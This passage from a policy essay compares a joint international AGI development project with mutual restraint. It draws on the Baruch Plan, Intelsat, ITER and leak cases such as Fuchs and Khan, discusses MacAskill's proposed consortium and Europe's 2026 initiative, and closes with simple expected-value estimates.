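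Disagreement over which side should concede first is the obstacle most likely to recur with AI. If China stopped training its own frontier models when a joint project began, American companies would still have better models and the engineers who built them. If the United States handed over its best models first, China could copy them and leave. Small matched steps would help. Each country could put a tenth of its largest data centres under joint control at a time, so neither would ever have given up much more than the other.

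Matched steps can't equalise knowledge, though. American engineers would still know how to train the best models, just as American physicists would still have known how to build a bomb under the Baruch Plan. So China would probably insist on having its own engineers inside the project from the start, which may be the demand Washington is least willing to accept.

Spreading data centres among the members would also give less protection than spreading uranium plants would have. A country that seized a uranium plant would still have had to build a bomb, but one that seized a data centre holding a finished superintelligence might be able to use the system the same day.

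### Would a joint project leak?

Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret from the public while employing about 130,000 people. But Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb. Later, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thinks stopping the spread of technology from a multinational project would be "hard, if not impossible".

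If the United States and China both belonged to the project, a leak from one to the other would matter less, because they would already share the results. The greater danger is that a member learns everything, leaves and finishes the work alone. MacAskill proposes making this harder by encrypting the models and splitting them among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock one. But chips have to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the data centre could try to copy it then. Encryption also can't stop members from leaving with what they have learned about training models.

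### Would it be too slow?

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that the United States, China and Russia can build something together, but also how slow this can be. The members signed an agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the reactor on in about 2016. A revised schedule in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034. The project is slow partly because each member makes components at home, so that its own industry learns to make them, and the components then have to fit together.

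Intelsat was much quicker. Its members signed an agreement two years after Congress passed the law that began the process, and the first satellite launched eight months later. A small group of allies negotiated the deal and left the hardest questions for a permanent agreement. The United States already had the technology, and its chosen company had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed.

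Delay is a serious problem for a coalition whose rivals are still racing. MAGIC would have no competitors as long as the ban on outside projects held, so working slowly and cautiously would mostly postpone the benefits of AI.

### Who would control it?

A project with a monopoly on advanced AI would have no equally capable rival to expose its mistakes or resist its orders. MacAskill names concentration of power as one of his main hesitations. His plan puts half the computing power in the United States, with kill switches that all the founders could use. New Zealand could shut down the world's most advanced AI during an unrelated quarrel if any founder could act alone, but if several had to agree, the United States might seize the data centres before they reached agreement.

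The plan is weaker on the timing of the permanent agreement. Intelsat's first agreement committed its members to negotiate a new one, largely as a concession to the Europeans. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power in the later talks. In the new agreement, the United States had to accept a cap of 40% on its votes from 1973. In MacAskill's draft, the permanent arrangements might not come until five years after AGI. By then the American lead could be growing, and the allies might have lost the bargaining power their chip industries give them now. If they want lasting limits on American control, they should get them before the project succeeds.

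### Would it become one more competitor?

A joint project that leaves everyone else free to build AI can make the race worse. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where two fully hostile teams take full precautions, adding a third team creates a 33% risk of disaster. The CERN for AI could have this effect if it became good enough to compete with American and Chinese companies. It would do less harm, and perhaps some good, if it mainly worked on safety methods that others could use.

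MacAskill avoids the problem among members by requiring them to stop most frontier training outside the project. But he would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get well ahead of everyone else. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over it, which is a bad trade if China stays outside the project and speeds up in response.

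### Support from governments

European governments have gone furthest towards a joint project. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, as announced in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing power and private investment in a new research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Its aims include reducing Europe's reliance on American and Chinese AI.

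That is a real commitment to building frontier AI together, but the coalition is small and includes only allies. The initial funding is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for three years. Speaking at the same Paris conference about a separate pledge by eight companies, President Macron said Europe could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The EU's other shared effort, RAISE, is more modest. In October it was collecting pledges of models, computing time and training for scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

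The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but these fall far short of a shared laboratory, as does China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The White House is already wary of letting the dialogue move towards global governance, and a joint project would go much further. Guerreschi, who leads a coalition of non-profits that wants a "Baruch Plan for AI", is trying to win over about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to back a treaty with China.

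### When building together beats holding back

In the earlier worked example, restraint is worth 0.70 to each country. Suppose a successful joint project is worth 0.9, slightly less than winning alone, and the project has a 5% risk of catastrophe. The project is then worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is more than restraint.

A more valuable deal also makes cheating less tempting. With racing risks of 5% and 10%, deterring a cheat required a 61% chance of exposing it in time under restraint, but requires only about 23% under the joint project. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because a cheat could use what it had learned from the project to finish faster.

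The result depends heavily on how members share control. A country that expects its partners to outvote it might value success at only 0.75. The chance of exposure would then have to be above 58% to deter that country from cheating, so joint development would be barely better than restraint as a deterrent. The project also has to be safe. If the project's own risk of catastrophe is above about 22%, restraint is better even for a country that values success at 0.9.

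Joint development makes most sense if the main rivals take part, have a real say in decisions and can detect secret projects, and if researchers need to work on very advanced models to make them safe. It is also more attractive if waiting has serious drawbacks, whether because AI could cure diseases or because better algorithms will soon make a halt impossible to enforce. If governments only want to see what their rivals are doing, public research of the kind Plan A proposes would show them much of it without a shared laboratory.

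Restraint is easier than joint development for governments that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, though they never shared their nuclear plants. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* notes that those talks fell far short of the Baruch Plan's aims but helped slow the arms race, and relied less on on-site inspections. Restraint could also lead to a joint project. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries could first ban the largest training runs at home, then build on those bans with a treaty that creates the consortium.
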